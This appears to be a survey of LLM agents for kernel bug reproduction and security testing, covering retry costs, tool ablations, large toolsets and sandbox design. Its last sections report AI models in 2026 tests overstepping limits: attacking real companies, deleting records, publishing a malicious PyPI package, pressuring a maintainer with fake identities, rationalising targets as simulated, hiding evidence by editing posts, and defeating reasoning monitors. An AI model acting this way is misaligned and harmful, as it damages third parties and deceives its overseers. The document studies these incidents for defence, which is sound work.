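The agent succeeded on 56% of the bugs in the first run and 52% in the second. If every bug had been equally hard, it would have succeeded at least once on about 79 bugs, but it did so on only 63. So the bugs differ a great deal in difficulty, with the agent almost always succeeding on some and almost never on others. Retries after a failure therefore go mostly to hard bugs.

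*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) explains how uneven task difficulty makes retries less cost-effective. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a collection and a 10% chance in the other half. One attempt per task solves 50% of the tasks, at $2 per solved task. Retrying the failures once raises the total only to 59%, because nine tenths of them are from the harder half. Spending rises to $1.50 per task, or $2.54 per solved task. If every task had a 50% chance, the retry would raise the total to 75%, and the cost per solved task would stay at $2.

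Huang proves that the price per solved task can never fall under such a policy, provided that a task's chance of success stays the same, attempts are independent and each costs the same. With up to two attempts, it rises by a factor of

1 + Var(*P*)/*Q*

where Var(*P*) is the variance of the success chance across tasks and *Q* is the share solved within two attempts. In the example, the variance is 0.16 and the factor is 1 + 0.16/0.59, or 1.27.

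K-REPRO's two runs also give an estimate of 0.16 for this variance, which is the share of bugs solved both times (0.45) minus the product of the two success rates (0.29). Huang's invented example therefore has about as much spread as the real kernel bugs.

The table estimates what K-REPRO's later attempts would have cost if the agent had retried only the bugs it had failed on. It assumes that each success cost as much as the average success in the first run, and each failure as much as the average failure.

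| Attempts allowed | Bugs reproduced | Estimated total cost | Cost per reproduced bug | Cost of each added bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | $402 | $7.18 | |
| 2 | 63 | $640 | $10.16 | $34 |
| 3 | 64 | $857 | $13.39 | $217 |

The average price per bug rises gradually, but the price of the next bug, shown in the last column, rises steeply and determines whether a second attempt is worthwhile. A company that needs to know whether its servers have a serious flaw would gladly pay $34. It might hesitate at $217, especially because the agents misunderstood the cause of many of the bugs they never reproduced, and another attempt seldom corrects that.

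Recorded runs from bug repair show the same pattern. Huang ran OpenHands with GPT-5 four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified and calculated the results of stopping at the first success. One attempt solved 59.7% of the problems at an average cost of $0.70 per problem attempted, and up to four attempts solved 70.0% at $1.32. Each additional problem solved cost $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. If a repair is worth $5 to its owner, the agent should therefore make at most two attempts.

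Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the cost per solved problem by 90% for OpenHands, by 77% for a set of twelve other coding setups, and by only 24% in simulated customer service.

These calculations assume that a checker stops the agent at the first real success. Without one, a user who runs an agent four times has four answers and no way to choose between them. Kernel reproduction has a fairly good checker, and engineers need only one successful program, which they can save and rerun. So for K-REPRO, the 63 bugs reproduced in at least one of the two runs are a fair measure of what two runs achieve.

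When an agent must get a task right every time, as in invoice processing, the most important measure is how many tasks it never fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127. When the researchers instead divided each model's total bill by the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 ranked first at $6.80, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second at $7.45, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third. K-REPRO's score would be 45 if only tasks completed in both of its two attempts counted.

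## Taking tools away and adding more

The most direct way to find out whether a tool is worth including is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a system, keep the rest the same and measure what changes. Pu and colleagues ran four ablations on K-REPRO, their agent for reproducing known Linux kernel bugs. Each covered all 100 bugs and both model configurations.

| What the agent lacked | XHigh, bugs reproduced of 100 | Medium, bugs reproduced of 100 |
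|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the full version) | 56 | 47 |
| GDB | 55 | 47 |
| Special command-line programs | 46 | 50 |
| Advice on how to work | 50 | 46 |
| The written description of the patch | 39 | 36 |

The researchers read the records of these runs and found that the agents had obeyed the restrictions. An agent without GDB, for example, never tried to install another debugger.

### How the agents made do

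Agents relied heavily on the command-line programs that configure the kernel's packet filter and traffic control. In the full version, 31 of XHigh's 56 successful test programs and 27 of Medium's 47 ran one of these command-line programs. Pu and colleagues then deleted them from the virtual machine and blocked any attempt to run them. After that, only 2 of XHigh's 46 successful test programs and 1 of Medium's 50 used a command-line program.

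The agents wrote more C code instead. The kernel's networking code receives its settings through a message system called netlink, and a C program can send those messages itself. The share of successful test programs that sent these messages themselves rose from 21 of 56 to 34 of 46 for XHigh, and from 15 of 47 to 37 of 50 for Medium. XHigh also called the virtual machine 20.7 fewer times per bug, and Medium called it 10.5 fewer times.

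For example, in the full version, the agent's C program for one bug built a netlink message incorrectly, so the message never reached the right part of the kernel. The agent switched to a command-line program that built the message correctly, and reproduced the bug. In the restricted version, it had to find its own mistake. It read the kernel function that sorts incoming messages, corrected the C program and reproduced the bug.

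Nothing took the place of GDB. A few agents tried to open the kernel's own tracing files, but the test kernels had those features switched off. To learn why losing GDB mattered so little, the researchers examined ten of XHigh's successes with GDB. The agent had mostly used the debugger to confirm that its test program reached the right code or changed a value as expected. It rarely made substantial changes to the test program because of what it saw.

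With the simpler prompt, which left out the advice on how to work, breakpoints in successful runs fell from 33 to 5 for XHigh and from 38 to 1 for Medium, but the number of successes hardly changed. So agents that had GDB could do about as well without using it.

In each of these three ablations the agent kept another way to do the same job. It still received the sanitizer's reports and the kernel's messages without GDB, and it could still write and compile C without the command-line programs. Pu and colleagues did not remove the ability to run a test program entirely. Glazunov and Brand's comparison in the Naptime experiment, where the tools made a large difference, was closer to doing that.

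### Why the patch's description mattered more

Kernel developers write a message with each fix to explain the change. In the fourth ablation, the agent saw the code change but not the message, and its instructions forbade looking up the message. XHigh reproduced 17 fewer bugs and Medium reproduced 11 fewer.

A patch shows which lines changed, but often not what went wrong before. Suppose a patch to a calendar program changes "<" to "<=" in one line. The developers might have been fixing a bug or tidying up, and the agent can't tell which from that line alone. If it also has a sentence explaining that meetings ending at midnight used to disappear, it knows what to enter to reproduce the bug.

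The researchers sorted the 100 messages by how much they revealed. Thirteen gave no indication of a bug to trigger, 79 mentioned a bug without explaining how to trigger it, and eight gave concrete steps. Removing the thirteen left XHigh's total unchanged and raised Medium's by one. Removing the 79 lowered XHigh's total by 15 bugs and Medium's by 10, so even a short account of the problem helped. Each configuration also lost two of the eight bugs whose messages gave steps, but eight messages are too few to show much.

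A debugger can't supply this information, because it shows values only at the places the agent chooses. An agent that has misunderstood the cause of a bug tends to choose the wrong places. Pu and colleagues found that GDB rarely helped an agent recover from that kind of mistake.

The type of bug also made a larger difference than removing any of the tools did. Excluding race conditions, XHigh reproduced 13 of the 15 bugs in which the kernel reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, but only 36 of the 60 in which it keeps using memory it has already released. Medium reproduced 13 and 29, respectively. To understand the first kind of bug, an agent mainly has to track sizes and positions. For the second, it has to work out when the kernel creates and releases each object, often across distant parts of the code.

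### Effects the experiment could have missed

The first three removals changed the totals little, but a single run on 100 bugs can miss a fairly large effect. When Pu and colleagues ran XHigh twice with identical settings, 18 outcomes changed. If a changed outcome is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between the two totals has a *standard error* of √18, so chance alone typically produces a difference of roughly 4 bugs. Differences of up to about 8 bugs are unremarkable.

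Without GDB, XHigh lost one bug and Medium's total did not change. With a margin of 8 either way, the true effect on XHigh could be anything from a loss of 9 bugs per 100 to a gain of 7. Averaging the two configurations narrows the margin to about 6 if Medium varies between runs as much as XHigh does, which the researchers did not measure. K-REPRO clearly doesn't depend on GDB, but the tests could have missed a benefit of four or five bugs per 100. With the simpler prompt, XHigh lost 6 bugs and Medium lost 1, which is also within the margin.

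XHigh's loss of 10 bugs without the command-line programs is harder to dismiss. The researchers call it statistically insignificant, with a *p*-value of 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. That value matches a test that treats the two runs as covering different bugs, which is less sensitive than comparing the same bug in both runs. By the measure above, a drop of 10 is just outside the range of chance.

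The drop may be partly due to chance, though. The full version's 56 was the better of its two runs, and compared with their average of 54 the drop is 8. Medium found three more bugs after the same removal. Testing three removals on two configurations also gives six comparisons, and one of them could easily look large by chance. The command-line programs may have helped XHigh somewhat, but it would take more runs to be sure.

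The evidence that the patch descriptions help is much stronger. XHigh reproduced 23 bugs only with the description and 6 only without it. If the description made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 experiments. Medium's split was 18 to 7, and one at least that uneven would occur about once in 23.

Running each version four times would halve the standard error to about 2 bugs. At XHigh's average of $4.02 per run, that would cost about $1,600 per version.

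### Specialised agents and general ones

Many agents for penetration testing add specialised tools, planning stages and stored knowledge to a terminal. Peng and colleagues tested whether these additions help by comparing 13 open-source agents of this kind with two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, on 22 practice challenges. The coding agents received a short prompt and a terminal in Kali, a version of Linux that comes with security programs. All 15 ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the total points that eight of the agents scored across the easy, medium and hard challenges.

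| Agent | Total score | Points from hard challenges | Total score without its knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 10 | 84 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 15 | 90 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 10 | 71 |
| Kimi CLI with a short prompt | 72 | 5 | (has none) |
| Claude Code with a short prompt | 69 | 5 | (has none) |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 0 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 0 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 0 | 57 |

The two general agents outscored most of the specialised ones. XBow-Comp is built on Kimi CLI, and its more elaborate prompt and knowledge base added only five points. Tinyctfer, which is built on Claude Code, scored lower than Claude Code did with a short prompt.

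Peng and colleagues traced part of Tinyctfer's weakness to its scripting tool. Tinyctfer requires the model to test its ideas by writing Python scripts, while plain Claude Code can run a single command and read the reply. Writing a script adds steps, and the script itself can contain mistakes, such as a syntax error, that make the test fail. Tinyctfer also kept less of the website's replies. After one failed attempt, it recorded only that the website had blocked the request. Claude Code received the full reply, which showed which character the website had rejected, and could adjust its next attempt.

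On the hard challenges, the general agents earned 5 points each, and LuaN1ao earned the most, 15. Between 11% and 20% of LuaN1ao's calls went to a tool that prompts the model to write down new hypotheses when it is stuck. The researchers suspect that this tool helped, but LuaN1ao also differs from the other agents in how it plans and how it stores its findings.

In a direct test of toolset size, CyberStrikeAI scored about the same with a reduced set of tools as with its full set. When agents lacked a specialised tool, they wrote Python programs to do the same work, much as K-REPRO's agents turned to C. This worked less well on hard challenges, where ready-made tools, such as a scanner that lists the services running on a machine, succeeded more often than code the model wrote on the spot.

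Extra calls didn't make up for a poor approach either. One agent, SickHackShark, averaged 155 tool calls on the easy challenges it solved, about 233 on medium ones and 506 on hard ones, with nearly the same mix of tools. Most of the other agents also responded to harder challenges by making more of the same kinds of calls.

The last column of the table covers *knowledge bases*, collections of security notes and examples that an agent can search. A review by Nie and colleagues found that documentation retrieval is the most common kind of tool in published security agents. Yet four of the six agents that Peng and colleagues tested did better without their knowledge base. Gaps of one to seven points could be luck, but the logs help explain why Cruiser gained 15 points. The agent had kept to the patterns of the example passwords in its knowledge base and got stuck at the login page. It found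 the right password by trial and error when it no longer had those examples.

Agents also seldom consulted the knowledge bases they had. LuaN1ao searched its knowledge base in only 22 of 44 runs, and these searches made up at most 1.8% of its tool calls in any run. K-REPRO's patch descriptions, by contrast, each concerned the exact bug the agent was working on, and the agent received them without having to ask. A knowledge base returns general material that may fit the target badly, and several agents spent a long time on a wrong idea they got from one.

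Changing the model mattered more than most changes to the tools. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 raised XBow-Comp's score from 77 to 99 and CTFSOLVER's from 88 to 106. The model also determined which tools were used. XBow-Comp's main agent can delegate part of its work to a subagent, but only Opus 4.6 did this, so removing the feature would have had no effect with the other models. On one hard challenge, Opus 4.6 gave the central problem to a subagent, which solved it in a context without the main agent's earlier failures.

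### What a large toolset costs

The more detailed measurements of large toolsets come from outside security. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, studied tools for managing servers and networks at Alibaba Cloud, where a single service can have hundreds of them. Descriptions of 120 networking tools took more than 166,000 tokens with two of the company's Qwen models, and more than 56,000, or about 470 per tool, with a model that splits text into fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, with a 200,000-token context, could fit 125 of the company's tools, and models with a million-token context could fit roughly 600 to 800.

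Even a toolset that fits in the context window is expensive over a long run. If an agent carries 56,000 tokens of tool descriptions through 130 calls, the length of an average K-REPRO run with XHigh, the descriptions add 7.3 million input tokens. At the cached price of Claude Opus 5.5, they add about $1.70 to the $2.45 that the example run cost before, although the agent may never use most of the tools.

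Large toolsets also slow the agent down. With 120 tools, Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments, and with 180 it took more than 200 seconds.

Models also choose less accurately from a longer list of tools. On ToolBench, a public set of tool-selection problems, the model that Li and colleagues tested picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 candidates and 78.2% from 640. On the team's own cloud tools, the share of cases in which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the toolset grew. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), a study of assistants for businesses, cites an earlier stress test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance fell by 7% to 85%.

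Agents sometimes choose the wrong tool because they see a sensible one too early. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) gives the example of a task about a message the agent has not yet found. Until the agent knows the message's identifier, only the search tool is useful. If it can already see the tools for later stages, it may call one too soon, which lengthens the run and can do harm if the action is risky. A debugging agent may likewise start changing files if it sees an editing tool before it has read the failing code. The pdb agent that Magnuson and colleagues built kept editing without looking at the running program until they withheld editing at the start.

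In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) show that the number of extra tools doesn't explain everything. Their software experiment gave agents one small job in an online code repository, which included applying a supplied patch to a file and proposing the change to the project's maintainers. They tried seven scaffolds with several models and checked the result in the repository. Five of the scaffolds could also connect to a server with 44 extra tools for the same operations.

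Adding those 44 tools had no consistent effect on cost. In thirteen comparisons of the same scaffold and model, the version with the extra tools used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the version without, with a median of 0.93. Much larger and steadier differences separated the scaffolds when none had the extra tools:

| Scaffold | Completed runs | Input tokens in the median completed run |
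|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 | 14,660 |
| Tau | 4 | 16,459 |
| Codex | 4 | 82,378 |
| Hermes | 3 | 83,954 |
| opencode | 3 | 137,800 |
| qwen-code | 4 | 297,649 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 410,797 |

The two cheapest scaffolds, pi and Tau, give the model little more than a shell and a few file operations, and they completed every run in this comparison. Claude Code sends the model 27 built-in tool descriptions, so its context holds around 22,000 tokens before the task starts. This starting context accounts for only part of its total, since the scaffolds also differ in their instructions and number of rounds. The rows cover different mixes of models, and the job was easy, so the table is weak evidence about tasks as long as a kernel reproduction.

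### Loading tools on demand

A scaffold can keep a large toolset without sending every tool description with every call to the model. It gives the model one tool that searches the collection and another that runs the tools it finds. The model sees a tool's description only when a search returns it.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) measured the saving on office work in a simulated company, with tasks such as finding a department head's email account and switching on an automatic reply. On 150 of the tasks, the researchers expanded the collection from one department's tools to those of all seven, although each task needed only one department's. The figures are averages over four models and two scaffolds.

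| Tools in the collection | Tokens per task, all descriptions sent | Tokens per task, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 294,000 | 206,000 |
| 898 | 1,144,000 | 237,000 |

With every tool description in the context, the larger collection almost quadrupled token use and lowered the share of tasks completed by 5.1 percentage points. With tool search, token use rose by 15% and the share completed fell by 3.1 points.

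Search took more steps than the other method in all 50 combinations of model and scaffold that Liu and colleagues tested on the full set of 420 tasks, with a median of 4.7 extra steps. It completed more tasks in 30 of the combinations and fewer in 19, with differences ranging from 9.6 points worse to 11.2 points better. They ran each combination once. When they enlarged their benchmark, they broke ties in favour of tasks that suited search, which may have helped it slightly.

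Search can also fail to find the right tool, and then the agent is no better off than without it. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) studied *skills*, written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Loading the whole library used 46,915 tokens per task and searching it used about 560, but the top five results did not include the right skill for about a quarter of realistic requests. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* cites a benchmark with 527 tools in which errors of this kind caused about half of all failures.

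Li and colleagues got better results by combining search by meaning with search for exact words, such as product names. Among 3,616 tools, the right one was in the top 15 results 98.2% of the time, and the model then chose it 81.6% of the time. In a separate test with real requests, an agent given 15 search results used 21,000 tokens and 6 seconds to select a tool, while an agent with all 372 tools in its context used 506,000 tokens and 56 seconds.

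Finding the right tool may still not be enough, because it can depend on other tools. Setting up a load balancer, for example, requires a network, but a search for load balancer tools doesn't necessarily return the tool that creates the network. With 3,616 tools, ordinary search found every prerequisite for only 24.5% of requests. The researchers solved this by working out the dependencies between tools in advance and adding the missing ones to the search results. Debugging tools have dependencies too, since an agent can't read a variable before it has started a session and reached a breakpoint.

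A comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues is weak evidence that loading tool descriptions on demand saves tokens. Hermes, their only scaffold that did this, sent 7 descriptions per request with the 44 extra tools connected. Its median completed run used 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for the four scaffolds that sent every description. However, the researchers warn that Hermes differs from the others in many ways, and it also used fewer tokens than most of them with no extra tools connected, at 83,954.

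The manual for CLion 2026.3, JetBrains' code editor for C and C++, lists 17 debugger tools for outside agents, including one that sets a breakpoint and one that reads the processor's registers. In the standard mode, the tools' descriptions stay in the agent's context even when nobody is debugging. In "router mode", the agent sees one general tool and loads the debugger's instructions only when it needs them. JetBrains recommends this mode for long sessions.

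Router mode makes most sense for an agent that debugs only occasionally. XHigh set breakpoints in 62 of K-REPRO's 100 full runs, so it would usually have loaded the instructions anyway. An agent with only a few compact tools would also gain little, because the extra search steps could use more tokens than the tool descriptions.

### Why better debuggers and code browsers still helped

K-REPRO performed almost as well without GDB, while the Agent-centric Debugging Interface raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's repair rate by 8.8 points. These results are compatible, because ordinary pdb also added almost nothing in the experiment with the new interface. K-REPRO's GDB tools work like an ordinary debugger, so removing them doesn't show how much a redesigned one would add.

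The experiments also differ in how small an effect they can detect. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the new interface gained 62 and lost 18, a net gain of 8.8 percentage points. The standard error, calculated as before, is √80, or about 9 problems (1.8 points), so the gain is almost five times the standard error. In the K-REPRO experiment, a gain of the same size would have been only about twice the standard error, and so barely distinguishable from chance.

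How much a tool helps also depends on what else the agent can do. Pdb helped much more in debug-gym, where the agent had no shell, whereas K-REPRO's agents could already run anything they wrote. The model's strength has a similar effect, since a capable model gets more out of a plain shell, as mini-SWE-agent's scores show.

Better code browsers mostly save money. AVRI, for example, cut costs by about a fifth without changing the number of successes. An ablation that counts only successes would show no effect from removing such a tool. Pu and colleagues report how many bugs the agents reproduced without GDB but not what those runs cost, so their results don't show whether the debugger saved money by ending some runs sooner.

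## Isolation, network access and logs

An agent's tools affect both how often it succeeds and what it can change. A tool that only returns lines of a source file can't damage anything, whereas a shell can delete the file, install a program or contact a remote computer, limited only by the account and machine it runs on.

K-REPRO's debugging tools differ in the same way. One sets a breakpoint, which pauses the kernel and does little else. Another runs any GDB command the agent writes, including ones that change the kernel's memory. Changes like that produced the four false crashes.

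Narrow tools can also combine into a broad one. A repair agent that can only edit a project's files and run the project's tests can still run any code, because the tests are files it can edit. The designer therefore has to limit both the tools and the environment in which the code runs.

### Containers, virtual machines and network blocks

An isolated environment of this kind is called a *sandbox*. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that evaluators run a model's tool calls inside a sandbox to limit its access to outside systems. A sandbox can have several layers, each of which blocks something different:

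| Layer | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and running programs | The kernel, which it shares with the host computer, and often the network |
| Virtual machine | A whole simulated computer with its own kernel | The network, if the machine has a connection |
| Network block | Connections to other computers | Files and programs on the same machine |

A container shares a kernel with its host computer, so an agent that crashes the kernel from inside a container also stops the host. The same crash inside a virtual machine stops only the virtual machine. Neither one prevents an agent with an open network connection from logging in to someone else's server.

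Most agents need some outside connection, because the model usually runs on its provider's computers. If the scaffold handles that connection from outside the sandbox and only the tools run inside, the sandbox can stay offline.

### K-REPRO's isolation and records

K-REPRO runs Codex and its shell in a container, and uses a virtual machine to run the kernels that the agent tries to crash. Pu and colleagues switched off Codex's built-in sandbox and relied on the container instead, so the agent could compile and run programs.

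A built-in control restricts internet access to keep the experiment fair, since many of the bugs have public write-ups. The prompt also forbids searching online for an existing test program, so that the agent does not waste calls on attempts that would fail.

Every run leaves a full record of the agent's tool calls, which show what it requested, and of the virtual machine's logs, which show what the kernel did. Recognising the false crashes required both the tool calls and the logs.

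They also used these records to check that agents had obeyed the restrictions in the ablations. The researchers enforced some restrictions technically, for example by deleting the command-line programs and blocking attempts to run them. The rule against looking up a patch's description depended more on the agents' obedience, because a shell command can retrieve the description from the project's history. If some agents had broken that rule, the experiment would have understated how much the descriptions help.

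However, the paper mentions no rule against changing the kernel through the debugger, and the agents did so in four runs. The audit is evidence that agents respect limits they have been told about, but much weaker evidence that they respect limits the researchers took for granted.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs.

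In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside company had built with fictional targets. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping their environment.

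| Model | Runs | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
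| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this in depth |

The last case is another reason to give every agent a tool for ending its run.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The models had been misinformed, and it seemed reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic later reran the models from points in the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September,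 Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. Stating this clearly would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but the Mythos 5 results are a reason not to depend on such statements.

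Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on a real network.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

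### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in late July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

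Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

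The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them. But the open network weakened the separation between runs. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines can't prevent this if they can all reach the same website.

Errors in the task made the misbehavior worse. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the errors explain only part of it.

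UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines the model's part in the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues study it in more detail in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

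### What the organisations changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation. It also added a program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the program detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

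Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, with a connection only to the model, and store the access keys outside it.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
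- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run.

The advice on phrasing comes from the incidents. An agent that is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a working connection may decide that the internet it sees is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured.

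UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most work had resumed by 1 October, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to evaluation design. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

After its models broke through a sandbox, OpenAI put more effort into isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's offline environments for training and testing, which its strongest models then tried to escape. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. A virtual machine is therefore strong protection but not a guarantee, especially against a model that is good at finding flaws.

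Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it short-lived credentials that the operator can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

### Checking the environment before a run

Anthropic and its partner had both believed that the network was closed. A simple test would have shown that it was open. The operator runs a command inside the environment that tries to reach an outside address, and starts the agent only if the command fails. The operator has to run this test everywhere the agent can run commands. In a setup like K-REPRO's, that means both the container and the virtual machine, because a block on one doesn't necessarily cover the other.

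The operator should also check that the intended target works. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agents turned to the internet after they had trouble reaching the fictional system they were supposed to attack. The same could happen in ordinary bug repair. If the operator forgets to start a database that a test needs, no change to the code will make the test pass, and a persistent agent with a network connection may look for another database.

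An agent without network access can't install a missing program or consult a manual online. K-REPRO avoids most of this problem by preparing the kernel source and the test machine in advance. If a task needs the internet, the operator can allow access to only the required sites, and preferably only downloads from them. A rule that allowed all traffic to PyPI would still have let Mythos 5 publish its package.

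### Logs that people can use

The earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had the transcripts. For most evaluations, it had reviewed only a sample of them afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved, out of 141,006.

Searching the records for specific signs works better. After its first search, with an AI agent, missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for evidence of internet access, such as public web addresses. This left 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. However, it relied on addresses appearing in the transcripts, and a record of tool calls doesn't always include them. If a repair agent runs a project's tests and one of them contacts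 a server, the tool call may show only the command that started the tests. A separate network log would show the connection.

A network log also doesn't depend on the model's account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to the wrong conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

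At UK AISI, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the first warning came on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would also have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene.

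Operators should store logs where the agent can't change them. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the UK AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Reviewers also need help with records this long. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps them follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.
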